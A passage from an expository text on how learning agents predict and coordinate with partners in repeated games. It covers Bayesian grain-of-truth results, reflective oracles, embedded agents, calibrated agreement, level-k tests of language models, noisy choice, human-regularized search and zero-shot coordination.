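| Pure competition | Low external regret | Little, in a long game |
| A dilemma with a partner that reacts to recent moves | Low policy regret | Partners with long memories |
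| A dilemma between agents whose designers can coordinate | An equilibrium of the repeated game, or an efficient learning equilibrium | Agreeing on the equilibrium and the punishment |
| A partner that may plan against the learner | Low swap regret | Bullying, and cooperation in dilemmas |
| Sellers setting prices | Low swap regret | Detecting violations from sales data |

An agent in a dilemma could combine some of these. Suppose it starts by cooperating and tracks how far its total payoff falls short of 3 a round. When the shortfall reaches 30, it switches permanently to multiplicative weights. It would cooperate with copies of itself and with tit-for-tat, and against a partner that always defects, it would lose only about 10 points before the switch. In a long game, its average payoff would never fall much below its security value. This is close to Loftin and colleagues' construction,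 with the shortfall from cooperation in place of regret. But the agent soon defects for good after the switch, so a partner that learns to cooperate too late can never restore cooperation.

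## Bayesian agents that predict one another

An agent can keep its regret low without predicting what its partner will do next, but game theorists more often model rational agents as Bayesians, which make such predictions. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each strategy its partner might follow. It updates these probabilities after every round and plays a best response to its current beliefs, taking into account how the partner would react to its actions.

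### A little weight on the truth

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) applies this model to infinitely repeated games. The agents know their own payoffs, see each other's actions, and value early payoffs more than late ones. Suppose each agent's prior gives some weight, however small, to the strategy its partner actually follows, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. The agents then learn to predict each other's play, which eventually comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

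A small weight is enough because the agent can't make many large mistakes. Let $w$ be the prior weight on the partner's true strategy, and suppose that strategy involves no chance. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent gives to the partner's actual move in round $t$, just before seeing it. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the agent's prior gave to the whole sequence of moves, and the true strategy alone contributes $w$ to it. Hence, however long the game lasts,

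$$\prod_{t} p_t \ge w.$$

The product falls by at least half in each round where the agent gives the actual move a probability of one half or less. With $w=1/1000$, there can be at most nine such rounds in the whole game.

Equilibrium follows because each agent plays a best response to predictions that have become accurate. These predictions are accurate only about what actually happens, so Alice may still be wrong about how Bob would have reacted to a move she never makes. Kalai and Lehrer show that some equilibrium nevertheless leads to nearly the same play as the agents' own. The result requires a game without a last round. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, show that the same condition doesn't guarantee approximate equilibrium in long finite games, the kind Loftin and colleagues study.

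### A prior over three strategies

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and they value a payoff in the next round 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now. Alice thinks Bob either always defects, uses a grim trigger (cooperating until someone defects), or is a quitter, who uses a grim trigger for two rounds and defects from round 3 on whatever happens. The table shows the total payoff Alice would get from each of her sensible plans against each strategy. In every plan, she defects for good once Bob has defected.

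| Alice's plan | Grim trigger | Quitter | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate until Bob defects | 30.0 | 13.0 | 9 |
| Defect from round 3 | 16.2 | 13.8 | 9 |
| Defect from round 2 | 14.7 | 14.7 | 9 |
| Defect from round 1 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 10 |

If Alice thinks the three strategies are equally likely, her best plan is to cooperate until Bob defects, which earns her 17.3 on average. This plan is a grim trigger, one of the three strategies. If Bob has the same prior, he chooses it too, so each prior contains the other's actual strategy. Alice rules out constant defection after the first round and the quitter after the third, and the two cooperate forever.

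A more pessimistic pair does much worse. If both agents assign a probability of 90 per cent to constant defection, 7 per cent to the quitter and 3 per cent to the grim trigger, both defect from the start. Their beliefs are again correct, and mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem therefore guarantees an equilibrium, but how good it is depends on the priors.

Now suppose both assign a probability of 75 per cent to the quitter, 20 per cent to constant defection and 5 per cent to the grim trigger. Each does best to cooperate once and defect from round 2, just before a quitter would. None of the three strategies does this. When both defect in round 2, each sees a move to which it had assigned probability zero, so Bayes' rule no longer determines what it should believe.

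We can repair the list by adding every strategy that uses a grim trigger up to some round and then defects. The longer list contains a best response to any prior over its strategies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is no longer true if we also add tit-for-tat. An agent that might be facing tit-for-tat may want to return to cooperation after a defection, and no other strategy on the list does that.

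### Why longer lists don't help

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why the difficulty is circular. Alice computes her strategy from her prior over Bob's strategies. If her strategy isn't in Bob's prior, we can add it, but that changes Bob's best response. His new strategy may not be in Alice's prior, and adding it there changes her best response. A solution has to be a set of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over that set.

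Including every possible strategy doesn't work either. For any method of predicting Bob's next move, some strategy always makes the move to which the method assigns the lower probability. Against this strategy, the predicted probability is wrong by at least one half in every round.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that the problem affects any list that an open-minded agent would find natural. He calls a list neutral if it meets the following conditions:

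- It doesn't depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the two players alike, and treats their actions alike.
- It includes trivial variants of each strategy, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.
- It doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes a deterministic one that always picks an action the randomising strategy might have picked.

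All the strategies that a program of limited size can carry out would form a neutral list. Nachbar considers games in which neither agent has an action that is at least as good as every other action whatever the partner does. If the agents are impatient enough, no prior lets an agent both learn to predict every strategy on a neutral list and have a best response on that list. In matching pennies and some coordination games, this result also holds for patient agents.

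The proof is easiest to follow in matching pennies. Neutrality means that for any deterministic strategy on Alice's list, Bob's list contains a strategy that beats it in every round. If Alice can learn to predict Bob's strategy, she will eventually foresee a loss and change her move. Her original strategy doesn't make that change, so it isn't a best response. A randomising strategy can't be a best response either, because its deterministic versions would have to be best responses too.

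Nachbar illustrates what can go wrong with an example in which each player expects the other to use one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fair coin toss. Alice wins a round if the pennies match, and Bob wins if they differ. The natural best response is to watch the other player's first move and then play as if it will continue. Suppose both open with heads. Alice plays heads from then on, Bob switches to tails, and Alice loses every later round. She has seen one head followed by tails, which only the coin toss can explain, so she believes that Bob is tossing a coin and that nothing she does would help. A learner with low external regret would soon have switched to tails.

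Fictitious play has the same flaw. Nachbar notes that a Bayesian agent follows fictitious play if it cares only about the current round and is certain that its partner is stationary. When two such agents play each other, both are wrong, since neither is stationary.

The theorem shows that an open mind isn't enough to ensure successful prediction, not that prediction must fail. It also doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always the better action in a single round. And the list of grim triggers isn't neutral, because it treats cooperation and defection differently. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) argues that agents need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, rather than every strategy on the list. He shows that rational agents can then learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination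 games.

### When payoffs are private

Nachbar's agents know the game, but *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) assumes that each agent knows only its own payoffs, and it doesn't restrict the agents' priors. It considers two-player games of pure conflict, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play starts, chance adds a small amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous range. The agents know the range but not each other's draws. They are perfectly rational, may be patient or impatient, and learn only from the actions they see. If the range is small enough, then with probability one at least one agent never learns to predict the other's behaviour, and play never settles close to equilibrium.

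The argument is simple if the agents care only about the current round. If Alice is certain to play heads, a Bob who predicts well must know this and is certain to play tails. Alice should then know that and play tails too. No pair of certain moves is stable, so at least one agent has to randomise. But a rational agent randomises only if it is indifferent between its moves. Suppose Alice gets 1.02 for matching on heads, 0.99 for matching on tails and nothing otherwise. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob will play heads with probability $0.99/2.01$, or about 0.4925. After any given number of rounds, only finitely many histories are possible, and each gives her one prediction. If a payoff is drawn from a continuous range, the chance that one of these predictions equals the probability that makes her indifferent is zero.

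The conclusion is the same for patient agents, but the proof has to rule out the possibility that they use threats and promises to keep each other predictable. Although the players cannot predict each other, an outside observer might still find that both choose heads about half the time, as they do under fictitious play.

This result is less discouraging for cooperation, because two agents that both want to meet don't need to randomise. If one goes to A, going to A remains the other's strict best response even when their payoffs change slightly. Foster and Young extend their result to any finite game if the disturbances follow a normal distribution, but failure then has only some positive probability, because a disturbance can be large enough to turn the game into something like matching pennies. In a coordination game with small disturbances, the probability of failure is tiny.

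### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Researchers took more than twenty years to find a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues found one using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle about whether a given program, run on a given input, will output heads with a probability above a number $p$. The program being predicted may use the oracle too, so Alice can query it about Bob while Bob queries it about Alice.

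Such questions can lead to paradox. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program itself will output heads with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs tails, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs heads, so the oracle is wrong either way. A reflective oracle avoids this because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals $p$, the threshold in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs heads with a probability of exactly one half, so the random answer is allowed.

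The same device lets agents choose best responses. Let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the long-run values of two actions, scaled between 0 and 1. The agent describes a program that outputs A with probability

$$\frac{V_A-V_B+1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If A is better, the oracle must say yes. If B is better, it must say no. If they are equally good, it may answer at random, with whatever odds keep all its other answers consistent. In this way, agents that have no reason of their own to randomise can still play a mixed equilibrium.

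The set of all strategies that programs can carry out using one reflective oracle contains every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to priors over the set itself. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this set because it isn't neutral. A best response that lets the oracle break ties is in the set, but its deterministic versions typically are not.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) completed the solution in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The four authors, who include Leike, write that the 2016 paper hadn't correctly stated or proved an answer to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They build a mixed strategy that gives weight to every strategy in the set and is itself a member. If each agent uses this mixture as its prior over the others, play in any known, computable repeated game almost surely comes close to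 an equilibrium. The agents don't have to know that the others are Bayesian. This is compatible with Foster and Young's result, which covers almost all payoffs from a continuous range, because computable payoffs form a countable set and a random draw from such a range has probability zero of being computable.

Nobody can run these agents, but Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate them. Its successive estimates eventually become as accurate as we like, but the program cannot indicate when they are accurate enough to use.

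A grain of truth is also not enough when the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing the rules. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads, so they win two-thirds and one-third of the rounds, respectively. Either could win every round by adapting, but each has a prior under which any departure from its routine would probably bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither tries. Agents that use Thompson sampling explore enough to avoid this, and the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to one. However, a best response here is judged only by future payoffs, and two agents that have ended up in constant mutual defection also meet this standard.

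### Agents that also predict themselves

A standard Bayesian agent forms beliefs about its environment, including its partner, and treats its own action as a free choice that gives no evidence about the partner. Meulemans and colleagues call such agents decoupled and propose embedded agents, whose hypotheses describe a whole universe that includes the agent itself. An embedded agent also predicts its own actions, so its choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

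Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, and an embedded agent holds these beliefs before choosing:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, it should expect its partner to cooperate with probability 0.8, so its expected payoff is $0.8\times3=2.4$. If it defects, that probability is only 0.2, and its expected payoff is $0.2\times4+0.8\times1=1.6$. It therefore cooperates. A decoupled agent assigns the partner's cooperation the same probability in both cases, so it always expects to earn 1 more by defecting.

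We can work out how much similarity this takes. Let $s$ be the probability that the partner makes the same choice as the agent because they are alike. Otherwise, the partner cooperates with some probability $r$ whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth $3[s+(1-s)r]$ and defecting is worth $1+3(1-s)r$, so the agent cooperates if

$$s>\frac13 .$$

In this game, an agent that cooperates lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so the similarity $s$ must exceed the loss divided by the gain, which is one-third. If the partner gained only 1.5, $s$ would have to exceed two-thirds.

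Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. Its action doesn't affect its partner's choice, so defection is better whatever the partner does. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that, if taken, would give it the most reason to expect a good outcome. An agent playing an exact copy of itself can expect 3 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects. Meulemans and colleagues defend the evidential view for embedded agents. A designer who deploys two copies of one program can avoid the dispute, because the choice of program causes either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

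The agents don't need access to each other's code. Similarity can come from a shared origin, such as a common base model, or from learning similar solutions to similar problems. Meulemans and colleagues also derive similarity from a prior that favours simple universes. If describing one agent takes a million bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about two million, but describing an agent and its copy takes only slightly more than one million. They prove that such a prior always makes an agent's own behaviour informative about its environment.

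Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for embedded Bayesian agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the strategies must be optimal given how similar the agents actually are. Embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, but reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct an alternative to reflective oracles, a prediction method that can reason consistently about universes containing other agents that use it.

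"Subjective" here means that an agent's beliefs about actions it never takes can be wrong. An agent that always cooperates never learns what its partner would have done if the agent had defected. It may keep believing that the partner would have defected too, even if the partner would have cooperated regardless. Two agents that believe they are alike can also both defect, each expecting the other to keep defecting whatever it does. As in Kalai and Lehrer's model, whether the agents end up cooperating depends partly on their priors.

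### A partner who isn't a copy

An AI agent shares neither code nor training with a human partner, though a language model trained on human writing may have picked up human decision-making habits. In a one-shot dilemma with these payoffs, the agent would cooperate only if it believed that its own choice shifts the probability of the human's cooperation by more than a third.

Records of past games could easily mislead an embedded agent. Suppose that people and AI agents each cooperate in 80 per cent of games described to them as teamwork and 20 per cent of those described as competition, and that the two kinds are equally common. Overall, people cooperate 68 per cent of the time when their AI partner does, and 32 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The difference is 36 points, just enough to justify cooperation. But it comes entirely from the description, which both players can see. Among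 games with the same description, the agent's choice doesn't help predict the human's, so an embedded agent that takes the description into account will defect.

In a repeated game, cooperation with a human doesn't depend on similarity, because the human can respond to what the agent does. The agent only needs a prior that covers the human's strategy. A prior over all computable strategies covers it if human behaviour is computable, but the guarantee may be useless in practice. If the shortest program for a person's strategy is a million bits long, a prior that favours short programs gives it a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The bound on prediction errors then allows a million rounds in which the agent gives the person's actual move a probability of one half or less. An agent with a better-informed prior would learn much faster, but someone has to supply the extra information.

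Even perfect prediction by the agent wouldn't protect the human. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires both players to play best responses, and people may not. If the agent learns that its human partner in Chicken always yields, its best response is to dare every time.

### Agreement between calibrated forecasters

Calibration is a weaker requirement than Bayesian rationality. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for its other predictions. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a condition of this kind is enough for a person and a model to reach agreement by exchanging predictions.

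Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Collina, Goel and colleagues don't assume a prior. In their setting, a person and a model see different information each day about an unknown outcome $y$ between 0 and 1, such as whether a patient will recover. They take turns stating estimates until they are within $\varepsilon$ of each other. Each one's estimates must be calibrated even when the days are grouped by the estimate the other has just stated.

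Let $q$ be one party's estimate and $p$ the other's reply. If the average outcome is $p$ on the days with that combination of estimates, then

$$\mathbb{E}(q-y)^2-\mathbb{E}(p-y)^2=\mathbb{E}(q-p)^2 .$$

Every reply that differs from the previous estimate therefore makes the forecasts more accurate. Suppose a doctor gives a group of patients a 60 per cent chance of recovery, and the model replies with calibrated estimates of 80 per cent for half of them and 40 per cent for the rest. The average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.20.

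The error can't fall below zero, so long disagreements must be rare. If the parties still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least a share $\delta$ of the days, another reply reduces the average squared error by at least $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Always predicting one half for a yes-or-no outcome gives an error of 0.25. If the error starts there, such a reduction can happen at most $0.25/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ times, which is 250 replies when $\delta=\varepsilon=0.1$. This is a worst case, and in the example a single reply removed 0.04 of the 0.25.

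In another version, the person gives no numbers and says only which action currently seems best, such as operating. The model then adjusts its forecast in response.

A designer can check calibration, unlike a grain of truth, by comparing a person's past estimates with what happened. A designer can also build a model that satisfies the calibration condition. But the method applies only to partners who want an accurate forecast and report their estimates honestly. It doesn't resolve conflicts of interest, such as when a seller gains from a buyer's optimism and so has a reason to misreport.

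## Assumptions about how a partner reasons

Low regret, calibration and a grain of truth describe how well an agent performs or predicts, but not how it reaches its decisions. Other models make assumptions about the agent's reasoning. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest using such assumptions to exclude the Bob who always waits slightly longer than Alice will stay.

### Limited depth

Level-k models sort players by how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player doesn't think about others at all, and the modeller has to specify what it does. A level-1 player chooses a best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses a best response to level 1, and so on:

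$$a^{(k)}=\arg\max_{s}\,u\bigl(s,a^{(k-1)}\bigr).$$

If a level-0 player in Chicken chooses by coin toss, daring against that player earns 2 on average and yielding earns 1.5, so a level-1 player dares. A level-2 player therefore yields, a level-3 player dares, and higher levels keep alternating.

In this model, a level-4 player thinks that everyone else is at exactly level 3. Cognitive hierarchy models replace this odd belief with the expectation that other players are a mixture of all the lower levels. In the Poisson version, the share of level-$k$ players is proportional to $\tau^k/k!$, and each player knows the relative shares of the levels below its own. Daring is the better choice whenever the partner's probability of daring is below two-thirds. With $\tau=1.5$, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of its partners to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, so it expects its partner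 to dare with probability 0.8, and it yields. That probability is 0.55 for a level-3 player and 0.61 for a level-4 player, so both dare.

Neither model explains conventions. If level 0 plays A in the coordination game, every higher level plays A too. If level 0 tosses a coin, level 1 is indifferent, so the model makes no prediction. The modeller therefore has to put the convention in at level 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, every level above 0 defects.

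Loftin and Oliehoek sketch a version for repeated games. Stationary strategies form level 0, strategies that adapt to a stationary partner form level 1, and higher levels reason about partners who adapt. They hope this would rule out pathological partners, but limiting depth isn't enough if players care only about their long-run average payoff. Suppose Bob gets the same payoffs as Alice and believes she will play one row forever. He can wait a million rounds before coordinating with her without lowering his long-run average. The Bob who outwaits Alice is therefore best-responding to a level-0 partner, which puts him in level 1. He can be excluded only if delay lowers his payoff, as it does in a game of fixed length.

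Depth is also hard to measure. In Chicken, an observer can't tell level 1 from level 3, because both dare. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore uses games in which every depth up to a limit leads to a different action. In one of them, two players each request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it. A player gets 24 extra for requesting exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for requesting exactly 1 less. If level 0 requests 70, level 1 requests 68 and gets 92. Each further level requests 2 less, down to 50 at level 10.

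They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on this game and three others. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random errors. The table gives the range across the four models when those errors were rarest:

| Game | Correct when told the depth | Correct when shown past moves |
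|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Auction in which everyone pays | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 1–3% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every game in the first condition, mostly because it stopped one step short at greater depths, though the individual steps were usually right. In the second condition, the models had trouble with opponents who didn't reason at all. The models identified the opponent's move correctly but then reasoned several steps too far.

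By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes a language model as having a fixed depth of reasoning that depends on its size. The two findings are compatible if a model has a default depth and changes it when the prompt gives it a reason to. In that case, a depth estimated with one prompt is a poor predictor of the same model's behavior with another. *CHBench* (2025) fits both level-k and Poisson models to language models' choices, but allows only four levels, including level 0.

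### Noisy choice

People make mistakes, and they probably make fewer when mistakes are expensive. Logit choice turns this into a formula. A player chooses action $a$ with probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's expected payoff and $\beta$ measures precision. With $\beta=0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes ever closer to a best response.

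In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, so a player in the model cooperates with probability $1/(1+e^{\beta})$, which is 27 per cent for $\beta=1$ and 12 per cent for $\beta=2$. In the model, all of this cooperation is error. The predicted rate also depends on the unit of payoff, because multiplying every payoff by ten while keeping $\beta=1$ would reduce cooperation to about 1 round in 22,000.

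In a quantal response equilibrium, each player makes a noisy choice of this kind while correctly anticipating the other's noise. The coordination game shows what this does to a convention. If the partner plays A with probability $p$, A earns $2p-1$ more than B, so in equilibrium

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(2p-1)}}.$$

For $\beta$ up to 2, the only solution is $p=0.5$. Players this imprecise can't sustain a convention, because each one's errors give the other too little reason to follow it. With $\beta=4$, there are two more solutions, one where both players choose A about 98 per cent of the time and one where they both choose it about 2 per cent. Like ordinary equilibrium, the model then fails to predict which of the two conventions the players will follow.

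A more serious weakness of logit choice is that real errors often go in one direction. Many of the low-value bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions kept bidding too much. An analyst who assumed logit choice and didn't know their values would overestimate how much they valued clicks.

The formula's predictions also change when the set of options changes in irrelevant ways. If A and B are the only options and are equally good, adding a second button that also plays A raises the predicted probability of A from one half to two-thirds.

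### The simplest best response

Thinking takes effort, so a partner may adapt only if adapting pays. Loftin and Oliehoek propose a rule they call computational rationality. Bob has some belief about Alice's strategy. Let $V(\phi)$ be the long-run average payoff he expects from strategy $\phi$, and let $|\phi|$ be the size of the machine that carries it out, such as its number of internal states. His strategy is computationally rational if, for every alternative $\phi'$,

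$$V(\phi)>V(\phi')\quad\text{or}\quad V(\phi)=V(\phi')\ \text{and}\ |\phi|\le|\phi'|.$$

He picks a best response, and if there are several, he picks the simplest. (The published formula has $\ge$ in the first condition, which would make the second pointless.)

In the game where Alice plays Up or Down and Bob plays Left, Right or Safe, again assuming that both get the same payoffs, Bob's simplest best response if he is sure that Alice will always play Up is to play Left forever, which needs one state. The grim trigger that switches to Safe after a single Down earns the same but needs two states, so the rule excludes it. If Bob instead thinks Alice is equally likely to play Up forever or Down forever, always playing Left earns him 1 on average, the grim trigger earns 1.5, and copying her choice from the previous round earns 2 with only two states.

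The rule also handles the case where Bob outwaits Alice. If he expects her to settle on a row, he can copy her and earn the same long-run average payoff without simulating her or counting rounds.

But size only breaks ties here, so the model puts no real penalty on thinking. If Bob assigns Down a probability of one in a million, the rule still makes him adapt, even though this raises his expected payoff only from 1.999998 to 2 compared with always playing Left. A more realistic model would subtract a penalty from his payoff for each state. If the probability of Down is 10 per cent, adapting raises his expected payoff from 1.8 to 2, so an extra state is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than 0.2. Size is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a short program can take a very long time to run.

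What the rule allows Bob to do depends on his beliefs. If he thinks that anyone who plays Down once will from then on predict his moves and mismatch him, it makes sense for him to retreat to Safe. Loftin and Oliehoek leave it to future work to find a learning algorithm with guarantees against partners who satisfy this rule or reason to a limited depth.

### Staying close to recorded play

Where records of human play exist, a modeller can start from what people actually do. Imitation alone copies their mistakes and tends to plan badly. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, instead model a player who wants a high payoff but pays a penalty for departing from human habits. The player chooses a mixed strategy $\pi$ to maximise

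$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The anchor $\tau$ gives the probabilities with which people choose each action, as estimated by a model trained on the records. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when $\pi$ equals $\tau$ and grows as they move apart. Against a partner whose strategy is fixed, the solution is

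$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

This is logit choice weighted by human habit, with $1/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, two such players reach a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose records of the coordination game show people playing A 80 per cent of the time. With $\lambda=1$, two players of this kind have only one equilibrium, in which both play A about 90 per cent of the time. The anchor thus selects a convention, which limited depth and noise could not do. With $\lambda=0.1$, payoffs matter more and matching on B is again an equilibrium, but an algorithm that favours the anchor from the start will still usually find A.

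Jacob and colleagues' algorithm, piKL-hedge, is a version of multiplicative weights for these modified payoffs. They prove that its regret, measured in those payoffs, grows only logarithmically with the number of iterations, and that its average strategy stays near the anchor. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the average strategy from the anchor is at most $1/\lambda$ in the long run. This limit is loose. In the example with $\lambda=1$, it would allow the player to choose B up to about 86 per cent of the time, and with $\lambda=0.1$ it would allow any strategy.

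In two-player games of pure conflict, the average strategies also approximate a Nash equilibrium, with an error that grows with $\lambda$. That result doesn't apply to Diplomacy, the board game for which the researchers developed the method, because it has seven players who need one another's support. The case for using the method there rests on experiments. With $\lambda=0.1$, the agent predicted recorded human moves about as well as pure imitation did, and against six imitators it scored 1.4 times as much as an imitator. In chess, for players rated around 1900, a search that stays close to human play raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent.

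A model with a single $\lambda$ treats everyone as equally attached to habit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single value with a distribution, in which each value of $\lambda$ describes a type of player. The paper's agent plans as if every player's $\lambda$ were one of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. It then chooses its own moves with 0.0001, which is close to pure payoff maximisation, except in the first turn, when it stays nearer to human openings. An agent built this way came first in a tournament with human players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same idea to the card game Hanabi, with different values of $\lambda$ representing different levels of skill.

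Anchoring a model to the average record of people's behavior can hide the conventions that matter most. If half of a population always plays A and the other half always plays B, the model will wrongly treat each person as equally likely to play either. In a new kind of task, the method also has no record to anchor to.

### Solving the same problem separately

Zero-shot coordination uses no records. It assumes that the partner's designer faced the same problem, wanted the same thing and used the same general method, but that the two designers couldn't agree on details, including names for the actions.

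*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained in self-play settles on one of the nine because the reward is higher, but a separately trained agent will probably settle on another. Two such agents match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever because it's the only one that stands out, they get 0.9.

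Other-play finds this solution by training each agent with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, and let $J$ be the score of a pair of strategies. The algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\bigl(\pi_1,\phi(\pi_2)\bigr).$$

Other-play shuffles the partner's labels, so an agent that pulls one particular 1-point lever scores badly because its partner is usually pulling another. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). By shuffling the colours, other-play prevents an agent from giving red a special meaning that a stranger might give to blue.

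The method needs a list of symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. They instead train a series of level-k agents at once. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) learns transformations that preserve a strategy's expected score, including ones that do more than swap labels. In Hanabi, applying the learned transformations to trained strategies lowered their average score only slightly, from 23.6 to 23.3 out of 25.

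*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they came from a fixed starting strategy, and to assume that both will play sensibly from now on. If the starting strategy ignores what the player sees, a move carries no hidden message, so the agent learns only what the rules of the game reveal.

Suppose Alice sees how a coin landed and Bob has to guess. They each get 1 point if he is right. Alice can press a red or a blue button, or she can show Bob the coin, which takes 0.2 points from each of them. Agents trained together would use the buttons as a code and earn 1 point each. Two agents from separate training runs have even odds of using opposite codes, so they average 0.5. With off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the buttons, so Alice shows him the coin and both earn 0.8. Repeating the procedure from this new strategy lets the agents build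 up conventions one level at a time. At the first level, though, the agent ignores any signal that works only by convention, such as another driver flashing their headlights.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows that other-play does not always choose between incompatible strategies. In its example, two agents each pull one of two identical levers in each of two rounds, and see each other's first choice before the second. They score 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Because the levers have no labels, the agents can only pick at random in the first round. If they happen to match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Each rule gives an expected total score of 0.5, and other-play rates them equally. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they mismatch in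 the second round whenever they matched in the first, and their expected total is −0.5.

Treutlein and colleagues fix this by having each designer train several agents and keep the one that scores highest on a tie-breaking function. In their experiments, the function is a neural network with random weights generated from a shared seed. They prove that a suitable version of this method is an optimal solution to the problem as they formalised it. However, they consider it unsatisfactory, because designers who can agree on an arbitrary seed could instead agree directly on which lever to choose.

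A preference for simple rules might justify repeating over switching. In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, none of the strategies that other-play rates highest is sensible, so choosing consistently among them doesn't help. One player has an extra task in the last round, and this irrelevant difference determines who changes levers after a mismatch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers should be allowed to share only high-level ideas, not seeds, parameters or code. They acknowledge that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they don't formalize the proposal.

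### Choosing from a library of partners

Ad hoc teamwork starts from the opposite assumption. The agent joins partners who weren't designed to work with it, but it has a library of types they might belong to. Many methods use this library as the prior of a Bayesian agent. After $t$ rounds, the probability of each type $\theta$ satisfies

$$P(\theta\mid h_t)\propto P(\theta)\prod_{r=1}^{t}P(b_r\mid h_{r-1},\theta),$$

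where $h_t$ is the history after round $t$ and $b_r$ is the partner's move in round $r$.

Suppose the library for the coordination game has two equally likely types, one that plays A 90 per cent of the time and one that plays B 90 per cent of the time. After the partner plays A twice, the first type is 81 times as likely as the second, so the agent plays A and usually matches its partner.

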